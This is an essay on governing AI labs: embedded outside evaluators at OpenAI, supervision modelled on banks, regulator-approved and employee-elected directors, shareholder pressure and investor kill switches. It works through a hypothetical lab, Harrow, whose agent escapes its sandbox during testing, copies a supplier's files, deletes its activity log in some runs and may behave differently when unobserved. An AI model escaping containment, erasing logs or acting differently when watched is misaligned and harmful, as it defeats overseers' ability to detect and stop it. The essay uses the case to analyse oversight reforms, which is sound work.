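Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the clearest route from an outside evaluator to a lab's directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose directors have the power to act on problems Transluce finds, will receive its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also raise disputes about access or redactions directly with the SSC if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them.

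The other terms are more restrictive. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides which requests for further access to grant. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it can say which requests the company refused. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

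Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot program as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the program and considers the four assessors good choices. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

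Evaluators have a good reason to want access during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

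Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators who can only inspect and publish their findings resemble auditors more than bank supervisors, who don't depend on any one bank for their pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs contribute to a shared fund for an outside supervisor, who could take a concern to a named manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The supervisor could stop the largest training runs, the release of very capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a restricted environment.

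A lab that faced an expensive stop could withdraw from such an arrangement, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think it would eventually need to be backed by law. They point out that bank supervision in New York also began as an agreement among the banks. But regulators can fail to use even the powers the law gives them. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years without using their strongest powers before it collapsed in 2023. Until an outsider can stop a lab, a direct line to a committee like the SSC may be the best substitute, provided the committee is willing to act.

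### Regulators who approve directors

In Britain, a bank needs regulators' approval before someone can become its chief executive, the chair of its board or the chair of its risk committee. The rule also covers the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit, but not ordinary outside directors. Regulators assess each person's honesty and competence, and the bank must put that person's responsibilities in writing. A similar rule for AI labs could require the chair of a safety committee to understand how developers test models. It would mainly address directors' expertise, though regulators could also reject someone with a serious conflict of interest.

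A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a director is competent. In 2010 British regulators approved a chair of the Co-operative Bank who had little banking experience, and three years later the bank revealed a £1.5 billion gap in its capital. Britain has since tightened its rules, but AI regulators would have less experience to draw on in deciding who was qualified.

The risk of political interference is a stronger objection. A government in a dispute with a lab, as the Pentagon has been with Anthropic, could refuse directors who seemed likely to resist it. Having an independent agency make the decisions, using published criteria and with a right of appeal, would help, though a determined government may be able to pressure the agency too. Waiting for approval could also leave seats empty for longer, which matters at a company where one vacancy can change who wins a vote. A lab might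 reasonably want approval to cover only the few most important roles.

### Directors chosen by employees or the public

In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Since 2024, China has required companies with at least 300 staff to put an employee representative on the board of directors or a separate board of supervisors. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that did not pass, would have let employees choose at least 40% of the directors at American companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Under that rule, employees would choose at least three of Anthropic's seven directors and at least four of the nine on OpenAI's company board.

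An employee director could hear concerns that never appear in the board's official papers. But employees at the labs often own shares, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, so employees might elect someone who wanted faster growth. Supporters could reply that a secret ballot would be fairer than a public letter, and that one employee among several independent directors wouldn't control the board. The director would also need protection from dismissal, because the chief executive could otherwise threaten their job.

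Publicly chosen directors could represent people who face the risks of AI but own no part of a lab. An elected official could appoint them, or a lottery could select them from volunteers. Until 2008, American law let the president appoint five of the 18 directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, but the government still had to take over the company that year. Public directors may also lack expertise, as the politicians on German state banks' boards did. Training and expert staff could help, but without them, these directors would probably depend heavily on managers.

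Volkswagen has both kinds of director. Employees and the state of Lower Saxony together fill 12 of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, but that board did not uncover the emissions cheating that American regulators exposed in 2015. Changing who chooses the directors can reduce their dependence on investors, but it doesn't ensure that they learn about problems inside the company.

### Shareholder activism and securities law

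In *Coming Soon*, a summary of *Public Good or Private Gain?* for the research organisation AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) identifies shareholder activism and securities law as ways for outsiders to pressure a lab once it has listed its shares. Both mainly help people challenge directors who have grown too close to management.

Activists can buy shares, ask questions at annual meetings and propose resolutions, such as a request to publish the trust agreement. At Anthropic the founders can outvote them, but activists could still embarrass the company by winning most of the votes the founders don't hold.

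Another approach relies on securities law. If Anthropic told investors that its directors had reviewed every dangerous model, and they had not, regulators or shareholders could sue. That risk gives the company a reason to describe its oversight accurately, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the description vague. Any compensation would go to investors, not to people harmed by a model. Vagueness would be less of a problem if the lab also had to publish the kind of names, dates and figures that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

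OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so these levers are much weaker there.

### Less power for mission directors

Fried and Reiter would let investors remove mission directors through a "kill switch" like the one Anthropic had when they wrote. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who know investors can remove them will back off before going too far. He also said needing the Trust's agreement could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

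OpenAI would have to design such a switch carefully. The OpenAI Foundation originally held 26% of the company, leaving 74% for all other shareholders. With that stake, the Foundation could block its own removal under a 75% threshold unless the vote excluded its shares.

Investors are most likely to use such a power to remove a director who delays a very profitable release. Fried and Reiter would reply that a high threshold protects directors from ordinary disagreements. A waiting period of several months between the vote and the removal would also let directors stop a particular release, but investors could then appoint people who would approve the next one. Fried admits that nobody has tested Anthropic's version of the power, which outside investors may have lost when the company listed.

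### Three reforms at one company

Harrow's board now has seven seats, one of which is empty. Its six directors are the chief executive, the president, an investor and three independent directors, one of whom is an AI researcher. Managers can release a model unless a majority of directors vote to stop them.

On day 1 of a safety test, an AI agent escapes from its restricted environment and copies files from a supplier's server. An engineer records this as a network fault, one of 200 minor incidents that month. Harrow plans to release the model on day 30, but the board's next incident summary arrives on day 60. The AI researcher would recognise the danger but doesn't hear about it in time.

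Suppose Harrow had internal auditors who reported to the board. If they checked 20 of the 200 incidents at random, they would have a 10% chance of including the misclassified one. If they checked all 15 that involved outside computers, they would be certain to include it. On day 12, they would tell the directors that an agent had reached a supplier's server and that staff had misclassified the incident. The three independent directors would propose a delay, but the other three would vote against it, and the motion would fail on a tie.

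Harrow also has an embedded evaluator who can report directly to directors. The evaluator repeats the test 40 times. The agent escapes in six runs and deletes its activity log in two of them, which a network fault can't explain. The full results reach the board on day 20. The AI researcher no longer has to persuade the others alone, and the investor may change sides, but the vote is still tied if the investor doesn't.

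Suppose the three independent directors form a risk committee that must approve every release. They refuse on day 22, which blocks the release on day 30, and tell managers to fix the problem and run the test 300 more times. If the agent never escapes in those runs, the directors can be about 95% confident that it would escape less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. They would still need to ask whether the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

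| Reforms in place | What directors know before release | Can the independent directors stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the escape | No |
| Internal audit | An agent escaped and staff misclassified it | Only with a fourth vote |
| Internal audit and embedded evaluator | It escapes in 6 of 40 runs and sometimes deletes its log | Only with a fourth vote, which is now more likely |
| Committee approval alone | Nothing about the escape | Yes, but they have no reason to |
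| All three | The full results | Yes |

The committee's power also depends on where Harrow writes it down. If an ordinary board vote could remove it and the chief executive could break ties, the other three directors could abolish it by 4–3 on day 23. Harrow could prevent this by putting the rule in its charter and requiring the independent directors' consent to change it. It could also fill the empty seat with a second AI researcher, who would give the independent directors a majority and could check their colleague's technical judgement.

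### What the labs have adopted

| Proposal | Main weakness it addresses | Has a lab adopted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee with technical members | Expertise | OpenAI, through its Foundation; Anthropic has a committee but no AI researcher on it |
| Internal audit of AI safety, reporting to the board | Capacity and independence | No clear public example; Alphabet and Meta have general internal audit teams |
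| Staff and budget controlled by directors | Capacity | None known |
| Publishing the Trust's agreement | Independence | Not as of October 2026 |
| Named decision owner, date, figures and tested stop | Independence | None known in full |
| Embedded evaluators | Expertise and capacity | Anthropic; OpenAI in a more limited pilot |
| Outside supervisor who can stop a lab | Independence | None known |
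| Regulators' approval of senior appointments | Expertise | Not at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Directors elected by employees | Independence and capacity | Not at OpenAI or Anthropic; Chinese law requires employee representatives at larger companies |
| Directors chosen by the public | Independence | None known |
| Shareholder activism and securities law | Independence | Available at Anthropic and other listed companies |
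| Investors' power to remove mission directors | None of the three; it makes directors answer to investors | Anthropic before its listing; unclear since |
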